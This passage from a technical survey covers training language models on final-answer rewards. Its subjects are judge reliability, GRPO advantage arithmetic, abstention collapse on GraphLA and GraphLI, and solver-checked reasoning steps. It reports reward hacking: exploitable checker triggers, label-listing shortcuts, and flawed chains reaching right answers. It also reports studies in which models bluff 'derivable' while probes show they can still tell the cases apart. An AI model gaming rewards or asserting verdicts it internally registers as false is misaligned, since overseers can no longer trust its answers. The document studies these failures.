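The figures depend on another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to find errors in each chain. They ran it three times per chain and reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. One model judging the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistakes. If its verdicts were independent, a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of flawed chains on each run would accept only 2.7% of them all three times, but repeated mistakes would raise that share. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that even nine different frontier models, used as judges, count for only about two independent votes.

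Wen and colleagues inspected many verdicts by hand, especially for problems where the base model sometimes gave the right answer but the judge accepted none of its chains. They agreed that the judge had found real errors. This is good evidence that the judge was right to reject the base model's chains, but weaker evidence about how many flawed chains it accepted from the trained model. Trained models may write more polished text, which can fool a judge. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained against a scorer of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers merely rephrased its responses.

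DAPO-Qwen-32B trained on answers alone, though, so its training gave it no incentive to fool this judge. The lead on AIME therefore probably reflects a real improvement in reasoning, but the exact share of valid chains, including the 0.7, is much less certain.

In a second test, which did not use the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on chains from different stages of training and measured its performance on AIME. Chains from later stages improved its performance more, and chains from the finished model brought it to nearly the finished model's single-attempt score. However, later chains were generally better training material even when the judge had found errors in them, so the test measures how useful the chains are for training rather than whether every step follows.

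### What the theorem predicts for deduction

Wen and colleagues tested mathematics and code, not deduction with an option to abstain. The calculations below extend their formula to Liu and colleagues' tasks using invented values, so the results are predictions rather than experimental findings.

Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are valid and that valid chains always end in the right answer. The pressure toward validity then depends on how often an invalid chain is right:

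| Question | Invalid chains that are right (β) | Advantage, valid chain | Advantage, invalid chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a price, guessing among 41 | 2.4% | +1.89 | −0.47 | 2.36 |
| Yes/no, even guessing | 50% | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.02 |
| Yes/no, cues make 70% of guesses right | 70% | +0.56 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| Unanswerable, 90% of invalid chains end in "Unknown" | 90% | +0.29 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
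| Unanswerable, all invalid chains end in "Unknown" | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Rad and colleagues' model, valid chains spread at a speed proportional to the last column when p is the same, so valid reasoning would spread about 2.3 times as fast on price questions as on balanced yes/no questions. Guessing on those yes/no questions slows learning but does not reverse it.

In theory the slower model would eventually reach the same result, but a training run can end before it does. False positives, where the checker accepts a wrong answer, also do extra harm. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

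#### Giving up early

The fourth row of the table combines two kinds of invalid chain that get different advantages. A chain that invents a price gets −3.39, while one that stops searching early and answers "Unknown" gets +0.29, the same as an exhaustive search. The reward therefore discourages inventing a price but doesn't favour searching properly over stopping early.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of response are all correct, the kind that was most common at the start comes to dominate. Giving up and searching are both always correct on an unanswerable question. This suggests a model that starts out giving up more often than it searches would end up giving up.

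The reward can even favour the worse habit, early surrender. An exhaustive search takes more text. If one in five searches runs out of space before reaching an answer and earns nothing, valid searches are right 80% of the time and early surrender is right every time, so J is −0.2.

Answerable questions push the model away from "Unknown", which earns no reward on them, but only when another rollout in the group finds the right price. Suppose the untrained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had the same chance of success on every question of a given type, 0.7% on answerable GraphLA questions and 18.9% on unanswerable ones. About 3% of groups of five rollouts on answerable questions would then contain a correct price. On unanswerable questions, about 65% of groups would contain both "Unknown" and another answer, and so would push the model toward "Unknown". Both percentages would be lower if some questions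 were easier than others. This imbalance would explain why plain GRPO left all three of Liu and colleagues' models at exactly 50%.

#### Shortcuts that beat the average

The theorem concerns invalid chains on average, but some invalid chains reach the correct answer much more often than others. The expected advantage of any type of chain is its accuracy minus μ, divided by σ. Training therefore reinforces every type whose accuracy is above μ.

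Suppose that on a yes/no task 20% of chains are valid and always right, 30% use a shortcut that is right 80% of the time, and 50% are blind guesses. The average reward is 0.69, and the expected advantage is +0.67 for valid chains, +0.24 for shortcut chains and −0.41 for blind guesses. The shortcut therefore becomes more common, even though invalid chains taken together have a negative expected advantage, consistent with the theorem. It starts to become less common only once average accuracy passes 80%. A shortcut that is always right would never become less common, and counting sentences to spot an unanswerable GraphLA question might be one.

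A model that tries to reason carefully can still make a mistake. If each step has a 5% chance of error, and any error leaves a 50% chance of getting the final yes/no answer right, careful reasoning gives the correct answer 82% of the time over nine steps and 73% over fifteen. The 80% shortcut is therefore slightly less accurate than careful reasoning on the shorter problems and more accurate on the longer ones. A final-answer reward does least to encourage valid reasoning on long deductions with yes/no answers.

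Experiments with other tasks show that models find such shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe an inductive logic benchmark in which a model is supposed to work out a general rule from examples. The checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns. Models trained with this reward often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

They also conclude that checker errors a model can learn to trigger do far more damage than random ones. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Answering "Unknown" to an unanswerable question is like the first case, and a random guess on a yes/no question, which is right about half the time, is like the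 second.

### A task where the reward does produce step-by-step reasoning

Wen and colleagues assume that valid chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task simple enough that they can prove how a final-answer reward changes a model's method.

The input is a shuffled list of arrows between points, which form two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. With n = 4, the chains might be a₁→a₂→a₃→a₄ and b₁→b₂→b₃→b₄, with a₂ as the start. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the start, here a₄. It writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct one and 0 otherwise, regardless of which points it wrote earlier.

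The task resembles deduction with one-premise rules, since each arrow works like "if a₂ then a₃". The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention mechanism lets each new token draw on earlier ones. The proof uses a version with a single layer and linear attention, which makes the mathematics manageable.

Ran-Milo and colleagues first prove that, for any fixed number of layers, there is a chain length at which a transformer can't reliably answer without writing out steps. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute. With written steps, one layer is enough, because it can look up the arrow leaving the latest point, write the next point, and repeat.

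However, a model can earn high reward without this orderly method. It can move back and forth along the correct chain for any length of time, stepping mostly backward and only sometimes forward, and still end at the right place. We therefore need to work out which method training selects.

#### Why training selects the direct route

For simplicity, the proof assumes that training follows the exact expected gradient and changes only the attention weights. It also assumes that, at the start, the model treats all points alike, slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones, and has some chance of switching chains. Under these assumptions, the model's behaviour is determined by its probabilities of stepping forward, stepping backward and switching chains.

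The main idea is the long jump, a move that changes the distance to the end of a chain by at least two. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain, because of the symmetry of the set-up. If h is the probability of at least one long jump, and S is the probability of finishing correctly without one, the expected reward is

$$(1-h)\,S+\tfrac12 h.$$

After a long jump, the model has only an even chance of reaching the right answer, so training reduces switching. Training also reduces backward steps, because they lengthen the route and give the model more chances to jump. Forward steps become more likely until the model follows the arrows one by one.

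This works only if the training data include enough easy examples, ones that start near the end of a chain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model jumps at 20% of its steps and otherwise moves forward. Starting three steps from the end, it avoids jumping 51% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.756. Cutting the jump rate to 19% raises that reward by almost one percentage point. Starting thirty steps from the end, it almost always jumps, and the same cut raises the reward by less than 0.03 percentage points, which gives training almost no signal.

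Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of training examples starts within a constant distance of the end of the chain, the model learns to step forward with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a time that grows roughly with n². The method then works from any starting point, including ones harder than those in training. They also prove that if every example requires at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The first result also requires the remaining examples to be hard, with none of medium difficulty. They think this is a limitation of the proof, since training also worked when this condition wasn't met.

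They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations similar to GraphLA's. On problems of complexity 15, the model reached 52.9% after training only on such problems, 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10. In a version where the relevant equations form a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the question and then calculating forward. GraphLA's training questions begin at a depth of five, where untrained small models already struggle, so they may include too few easy examples for this mechanism to work well.

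#### What the proof does not cover

The proof applies only to tasks that the model can't solve without writing steps. For any number of layers, some chain is too long to answer in one step, but this doesn't show that a 14-equation GraphLA question is too long for a modern network with dozens of layers. If a network can find the answer internally, it can earn a final-answer reward without writing a sound derivation, and models can learn some tasks equally well without writing any reasoning. GraphLI questions with a usable cue are even less likely to require a sound written derivation.

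The toy model's design also guarantees a form of faithfulness before training begins. Under the proof's assumptions, its next output depends only on the latest point and the list of arrows, so any information about where it started must pass through the text. A full-sized language model, by contrast, can carry intermediate results in its internal activations alongside whatever it writes.

Finally, every question in the task has an answer that the model can find by following one chain to its end, so it never has to establish that no route exists. The proof therefore supports using final-answer rewards to teach long derivations when there are easy examples to learn from. It gives no comparable reason to expect a model to search exhaustively before answering "Unknown".

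## Training on final answers alone: what models answer and when they abstain

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment these predictions are about. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on about 5,300 questions from each dataset, roughly half of them unanswerable. They also tried preparing the models before this training, either with SFT on worked solutions or with a round of GRPO on smaller problems, which they call Easy-to-Hard training. They tested the models on 594 new GraphLA questions and 300 new GraphLI questions.

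Each cell below gives accuracy on unanswerable questions, then on answerable ones:

| Dataset and training | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA, plain GRPO | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GraphLA, SFT then GRPO | 100% / 5.1% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 98.0% / 4.7% |
| GraphLA, Easy-to-Hard | 100% / 0% | 99.3% / 94.9% | 89.2% / 99.0% |
| GraphLI, plain GRPO | 49.7% / 71.6% | 84.1% / 72.9% | 38.6% / 61.3% |
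| GraphLI, SFT then GRPO | 60.0% / 56.1% | 62.8% / 65.8% | 0% / 100% |
| GraphLI, Easy-to-Hard | 85.5% / 88.4% | 99.3% / 82.6% | 82.8% / 94.8% |

### "Unknown" every time

Plain GRPO on GraphLA left all three models apparently answering "Unknown" to every question.

Further training does little to change a model that always answers "Unknown". All five rollouts give the same answer, so they are either all right or all wrong, and their advantages are zero. Apart from any effect of response length, the only remaining training signal is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which Liu and colleagues weighted at 0.001.

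Their sampling settings probably made it harder for the model to stop answering "Unknown". They sampled rollouts at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and kept only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. Suppose the choice between "Unknown" and a price comes down to one token with two candidates. If the model gives "Unknown" 86% and the price 14%, the temperature raises "Unknown" above 95%. The model would then never write a price during training, so the reward could never reinforce one.

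A model can get into this state if it can't yet tell which questions are answerable. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, always writing "Unknown" earns an average reward of u. Always trying to work out a price earns (1 − u)p, where p is the success rate on answerable questions. When u is one half, "Unknown" earns more at every p below 1, and the untrained models had a p below 1%. A model has to learn to tell the questions apart before answering earns more than always writing "Unknown", but its early attempts to answer are rarely rewarded.

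In a deductive task, "Unknown" is a claim that the premises don't settle the question. These models made that claim falsely on half of the test questions, so their behavior was neither honest nor cautious. Their "Unknown" also gives no information about whether a question is answerable. A reader who starts with a 50% probability that a question is unanswerable should still hold that probability after seeing it. After Easy-to-Hard training, an "Unknown" from the 1.7B model raises the probability from 50% to at least 95%.

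SFT on worked solutions did not prevent the drift. The 1.7B model answered 33.3% of answerable GraphLA questions correctly after SFT alone and 23.2% after GRPO was added. The 3B model fell from 7.7% to 4.7%, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

Results differed on GraphLI, where overall accuracy after plain GRPO was 50% for the 3B model, 61% for the 0.6B model and 78% for the 1.7B model. A model that guesses evenly between "Yes" and "No" gets a mix of right and wrong answers in 94% of groups of five, so zero advantages should be rare. They don't easily explain why the 3B model learned nothing, unless it kept giving the same answer on all five attempts. With SFT first, the 3B model ended up answering "Yes" to everything. Its overall accuracy of 51.7% is close to what the GraphLA models scored by answering "Unknown", but it makes the opposite error of claiming that every conclusion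 follows.

### How purely outcome-based the reward was

Liu and colleagues say in their main text that GRPO optimises only for final outcomes. In the appendix, they describe a reward that combines a length term with "logic-implication verification", and say that this encourages logically consistent reasoning steps. They don't say what the verification checks. It could compare the final answer with the label, which records whether the premises imply the conclusion, or it could check the steps themselves.

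The first reading seems more likely, because Liu and colleagues report separately that they tried many process rewards and found none that worked, which would be odd if their main reward already contained one. But the description is too short to rule out the second reading, and the GRPO results are evidence about outcome-only rewards only if the first is right.

The length term may cause a smaller problem. If it penalizes every token, two "Unknown" rollouts of different lengths get different rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that small difference into full-sized advantages. A group whose rollouts all answer "Unknown" would then still train the model, but only to change the length of its response. If the term applies only to responses over the maximum target of 4,096 tokens, this problem doesn't arise for shorter ones.

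### Starting with easier problems

In Easy-to-Hard training, GRPO first ran on GraphLA questions with five dishes and prices from 5 to 20 dollars, then on the full questions with 15 dishes. For GraphLI, the first round used chains of two to five steps, and the second used chains of 15 steps.

Overall accuracy on GraphLA rose from 50% to 94% for the 3B model and 97% for the 1.7B model. The 3B model found the right price on 99% of answerable questions, far more than guessing could achieve, so it very probably learned the calculation. It abstained less reliably, failing to answer "Unknown" on about 11% of unanswerable questions.

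The target questions were the same as in the plain GRPO runs, so plain GRPO failed partly because the models almost never produced a correct price for the reward to reinforce. This fits the proof about following arrows, in which training succeeds only with enough easy examples.

The starting problems have to be easy for the particular model, though. The 0.6B model still answered "Unknown" to everything after starting with five dishes. When Liu and colleagues used eight dishes in the first round, the 3B model failed completely, while the 1.7B model learned faster than it had with five. On GraphLI, where a guess is right half the time, Easy-to-Hard training worked for all three models, with overall accuracy between 87% and 91%. The 0.6B model can therefore learn at least some deduction from final answers, even though it failed on GraphLA.

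### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Liu and colleagues could label every question, so a wrong verdict received no reward. Labels aren't always available. For example, if a model says that a Python function is buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a test can confirm the claim, but no test can confirm that a function is correct. Training that relies on tests will therefore reward the model for answering "correct" on every buggy function that passes them.

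Bottman and Oblomkov studied what GRPO does with such a reward. Their main experiments use the Datalog questions described earlier, with proofs and closures as certificates. The reward has four values:

| Verdict and certificate | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b (0.6 in the main runs) |
| "Not derivable" with a valid closure | r (varied between runs) |
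| "Not derivable" with an invalid closure | 0 |

In the second row, the model gets a reward for answering "derivable" even when that answer is false. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff, and they measure honesty as the share of underivable questions on which the model says "not derivable", whether or not its closure is valid. They reward bluffs deliberately so that "derivable" stands in for a claim of "correct" that can't be checked. An outcome reward based on known labels would be zero for a bluff, so their results don't show that such a reward teaches bluffing.

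On an underivable question, a bluff always earns a reward of b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's closures are valid. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when pr/b is above 1.

In one of their settings, p = 0.77, b = 0.6 and r = 0.737. An attempt earns 0.57 on average, so the ratio is 0.95 and a bluff earns slightly more. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with three bluffs and five attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of about +0.02 and each attempt about −0.01. These advantages are small, but training reinforces bluffs this way at every step.

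#### The full condition

Updates on derivable questions matter too. "Derivable" is the right answer there, so training on them makes the model more inclined to say it everywhere. To a first approximation, a step makes the model more honest on underivable questions when

$$W_t\,(\tilde p\,r-b) > s\,W_o\,c.$$

If h is the probability that the model answers "not derivable" on a question, then h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. The symbols mean:

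- **p̃** is the success rate of attempts on underivable questions, weighted by h(1 − h).
- **r** and **b** are the payments for a valid closure and for an unproved "derivable".
- **W_t** is the sum of h(1 − h) over the underivable questions, and **W_o** is the same sum over the derivable ones.
- **c** is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on derivable questions, on average.
- **s** is the coupling, which measures how far an update on a derivable question moves the verdict on an underivable one, compared with an update on another underivable question.

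Dividing both sides by W_t b gives the condition p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o c / (W_t b) is the extra margin needed to outweigh the effect of the derivable questions.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured s from the model's gradients before reinforcement learning and got 1.03 on questions with two-level proofs. A value near 1 means the model's verdict behaves almost like a single habit shared by all questions. With W_o/W_t at 1.57 and c near 1, κ is about 2.7, so the ratio would have to exceed 3.7 for honesty to rise from the first step.

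This explains why honesty fell early in runs with a ratio of 1.07 or 1.25, from 99% to between 84% and 94%. It then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. The model soon became sure of its verdicts on derivable questions, which reduced W_o and with it κ.

The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that a 3B coding model recognised fell from 66% to zero, and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

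Rewarding the honest verdict, "buggy", too highly does similar damage. The measured couplings predicted that above a reward ratio of about 2.2, the two code models would start calling correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training, but at 3 they recognised only 45% and 52%.

#### A checker against a lottery

A checker rewards only valid attempts, so p can rise during training. To test whether this matters, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but producing better closures did not increase it.

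At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1. All four models trained with the lottery ended at 1% honest or less. At a ratio of 0.80, the model trained with the checker did not recover either, because it stopped making attempts before its success rate had risen enough.

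The same reasoning suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. On questions with three-level proofs, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward for valid certificates only, then switched to a setting where the original model's ratio was 0.92. The trained model ended up 78% to 82% honest in three runs, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained in that setting from the start. As with Easy-to-Hard training, the model was already good at the task when the harsher setting began.

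No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse in any of the seven conditions. But most of the measured limits come from single runs, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters.

#### What carries over to known labels

The condition applies to GraphLA when b is zero. The questions at risk are now the answerable ones, where a correct price earns 1 and "Unknown" earns nothing. With r = c = 1, prices become more common when W_t p̃ > s W_o, where W_o now covers the unanswerable questions. If the model is equally undecided on both halves, its success rate must exceed s. With s near 1, no success rate below 100% is enough, as in the earlier comparison. Easier problems could help by raising p̃ and by teaching the model to treat the two halves differently, which would lower s.

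This extension is only a rough guide, partly because Liu and colleagues divide advantages by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower their own threshold from 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't train that way.

One experiment trained a 1.5B model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering should score higher on average than abstaining as long as λ is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With λ at a quarter of that threshold, the trained models abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With λ at four times the threshold, they abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the starting model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. On those problems "I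 don't know" was false, and it resulted more from the penalty than from the limits of the model's ability.

#### Models that still register the difference

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether collapsed models could still tell derivable questions from underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds. They then applied the same probe to ten collapsed models, which now answered "derivable" to nearly every question. Given one question of each kind, the probe ranked the pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

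The probe's scores for underivable questions had shifted, so its original cutoff mislabelled more than half of them, but the information was still there. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar in large reasoning models, which fail to abstain on unsolvable problems even though their internal states indicate that the problems are unsolvable. A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, but its presence makes it hard to attribute the collapse to a lack of that information.

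These Datalog models state the verdict before writing the certificate, so the certificate can't be the reasoning that produced the verdict. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning written before an answer is faithful.

### Abstention after ordinary reasoning training

Most reasoning training uses only questions that have answers, so it occasionally rewards a guess but never a refusal to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often after training.

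Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the figure from 8% to 85%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set.

The mix of questions helps explain why this worked so much better than GraphLA's even split. By the earlier comparison, when 10% of questions are unanswerable, refusing every question earns less reward than answering every question as long as the model solves more than about 11% of the answerable ones. Models that solve half of their problems are well above that threshold. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of the word problems after training with 10% unanswerable questions, probably because it refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusal. It learned to refuse when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable.

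Shi and colleagues also tested the models on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 9% to 99%, which they take as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The test doesn't establish this, because all of its questions were unanswerable and the answerable questions in their evaluation were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have done just as well.

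*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of abstention across 20 datasets with questions that lack context, rest on false premises or have no known answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The loss extended to maths and science, the subjects that such training targets. The models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty.

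The two models behind this 24%, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating written reasoning. The figure is therefore weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning, though it is often cited as one. A more relevant result comes from Tülu 3, a series of models saved after successive stages of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage with verifiable rewards reduced abstention in these models, although post-training as a whole increased it for most types of question. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

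More recent work rewards abstention from the start. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model with a more detailed reward. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and an explanation that correctly identified the missing information earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, "I don't know" earned −1. This reward discourages abstaining on every question. Leaving aside a small reward for format, a model that always said "I don't know" without a useful explanation would average −0.61, while one that always answered could never fall below zero.

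Liang and colleagues report that their model was far better at abstaining than the model it started from and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions. But their training did not reward final answers alone, because most of the reward for abstaining depended on an explanation, which a second language model compared with a reference.

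## Checking whether each reasoning step is valid

Scoring anything beyond the final answer requires a way to tell good steps from bad ones. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues relied on people for this in a comparison on grade-school maths, which was the starting point for the evidence that models can reach right answers through wrong steps. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as supervising the steps, but getting the steps right as well required human feedback on them or a learned reward model that imitated that feedback. Their best system made a wrong step in 3.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

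Researchers have since learned to check deductions with programs, so they can score every step of every rollout during training instead of paying people to label a sample. They have also found that on harder deductive problems, far more than 14% of correct answers can have flawed reasoning behind them.

### From sentences to a verdict

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, give this example:

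1. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
2. If Candy stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
3. Hattie has moral courage.
4. Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The question is whether the statement "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false.

The first stage is translation. Sentence 3 becomes courage(Hattie), and sentence 4 becomes "for every x, if courage(x) then stands(x)". The dataset, ProverQA, supplies these formulas, so the model doesn't have to translate the premises itself. The model reasons in prose and then lists its steps in a fixed format:

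| Step | Uses | Conclusion | Rule named |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 3, 4 | stands(Hattie) | universal instantiation + modus ponens |
| s2 | 1, s1 | not not respect(Hattie) | modus ponens |

A program called a solver checks s1 by testing whether the step's two premises can both be true while Hattie does not stand up for her principles, which is the opposite of the step's conclusion. They can't, so the step is valid. The same test works for s2, whose conclusion matches the answer option "false". If s1 had cited sentences 2 and 3 instead, the solver would have found a countermodel, a situation in which both sentences are true but Hattie doesn't stand up for anything, and this would prove the step invalid.

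Rule matching is stricter. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, run the solver first and then check that the step fits the pattern of the rule it names. For example, "implication elimination" needs "if A then B" and A, and must conclude B. A step passes only if its rule is on a fixed list and every earlier step it relies on has passed too. Both steps of the Hattie proof would fail this check. The rule named in s1 isn't on the list, and s2 relies on s1 and names "modus ponens", which the list calls "implication elimination". Zhang and colleagues include the list in their prompt, so their models know which names to use, but a proof can still score two out of two for validity and zero out of two for rules.

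A third method uses a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for proofs that a program verifies line by line. In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a Lean proof of the statement in question or of its negation. All of these methods need formulas, so researchers use another language model to check ordinary prose directly for errors.

### What the checks can miss

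A solver or proof assistant checks only the formulas. If sentence 4 had read "Only people with moral courage stand up for their principles", but the translation still made courage imply standing up, the solver would accept s1 even though the sentence doesn't support it. Reversing the implication when translating the original sentence would make the solver reject a valid step.

*VeriLogic* acknowledges that checking a proof does not establish that its premises faithfully translate the original text. In its tests, 58% of translations passed Lean's checks at first, and 99.6% passed after several rounds of repair guided by Lean's error messages. The repairs mainly fixed declarations, types and target statements. A translation can pass Lean's checks and still mean something different from the original sentence, so the 99.6% figure does not measure how many translations are correct.

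Reference material can be wrong as well. People wrote the problems and logical annotations in FOLIO, a widely used dataset, and other researchers have since released corrected annotations, which *VeriLogic* cites. A checker that relies on a faulty annotation will reject good reasoning or accept bad reasoning. Reference derivations can also mislead if they are longer than necessary, like the ProverQA chains that Juran and colleagues examined. One measure that Zhang and colleagues use compares the number of steps in a proof with the number in the reference, so a valid shortcut counts as a deviation.

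Solver errors seem to be a minor problem once the formulas are right. Zhang and colleagues rechecked more than 31,000 steps written by 7B Qwen models with four logic programs, and no two programs gave opposite verdicts on a step. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge 2,000 of the steps from the formulas alone. Its judgments matched the solver's on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps for which the solver had a definite answer.

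Judging a whole passage of prose is harder, and there is less evidence that models do it well. Chen, Zhou and Zhang used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a judge and checked its verdicts by hand on 20 responses. It made no mistakes on the ten from a model trained on final answers, nine of which contained errors. On the ten from their step-rewarded model, it was slightly too strict, rejecting two over minor faults such as misnaming a rule. But it accepted only about four of the 20 responses, which is too few to show how often it accepts bad reasoning, the error that would inflate a score.

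#### A failed proof does not mean "unknown"

A failed search for a proof doesn't show that no proof exists. *VeriLogic* allows three answers, "True", "False" and "Unknown", and states that failing to prove either a statement or its negation does not certify "Unknown".

In its training data, each "True" or "False" question had to come with a proof that Lean accepted, but an "Unknown" question only had to pass the translation check. So no formal evidence supports the "Unknown" labels. Certifying one would require two situations that fit the premises, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, as in the lift question.

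#### A valid proof may not match the prose

Chen, Zhou and Zhang first asked their 7B model to write a complete Lean proof after its prose reasoning. Few proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted of a single command, `simp`, which tells Lean to simplify the goal automatically. Such a proof shows that the conclusion follows, but it has little to do with the steps in the prose.

Their list of formal steps is closer to the prose, but the model still writes the list after the prose, and the solver checks only the list. The prose could contain a bad inference that the list leaves out, so they measured reasoning quality with the model judge as well as the solver.

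### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in two ways on 769 ProverQA problems. The outcome-only version earned 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. Their own reward, PRoSFI, has four levels:

- 1.0 for a right answer with every listed step verified
- 0.3 for a right answer with at least one step unverified
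- 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format
- 0 for anything else

In the invented group of five rollouts on the heating question, rollouts A and B both gave the right answer, but B claimed that the lift must be running because Ana is at work.

| Rollout | Outcome-only advantage | PRoSFI reward | PRoSFI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid steps, right answer) | +1.22 | 1.0 | +1.95 |
| B (invalid step, right answer) | +1.22 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
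| C, D and E (wrong answers) | −0.82 | 0.1 | −0.63 |

PRoSFI turns the push toward B into a slight push away from it, but only because A is in the group. If both right answers had come from flawed reasoning, the rewards would have been 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the advantages would again have been +1.22 and −0.82. PRoSFI therefore works like an outcome-only reward until the model produces at least one fully verified chain.

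In the results below, a response counts as sound if its answer is right and the judge finds no error in the reasoning. Each cell gives the share of right answers, then the share of sound responses:

| Test set | Outcome-only | PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3% / 22.0% | 93.0% / 76.1% |
| ProverQA, extra hard | 87.0% / 11.9% | 91.9% / 56.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, 2 people | 99.6% / 64.8% | 99.8% / 86.6% |
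| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | 94.3% / 47.9% | 97.4% / 80.9% |

On the hard problems, the two models gave about the same number of right answers, but roughly three-quarters of the outcome-only model's right answers came with flawed reasoning. In one case, the model inferred that a woman named Miracle was not self-centred because she was community-oriented, and then treated "not self-centred" as "selfless", which the premises didn't support. In another, it concluded that a man named Alvaro had overcome a challenge because he was motivated or pursuing his goals. Both inferences are plausible in everyday life, but they use outside knowledge that a deduction shouldn't need.

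Before training, the model gave the right answer 46.0% of the time and a sound response 9.0% of the time. Outcome-only training more than doubled the share of sound responses, in line with the theorem of Wen and colleagues. But it also raised the share of responses with a right answer and flawed reasoning, from 37% to 69%.

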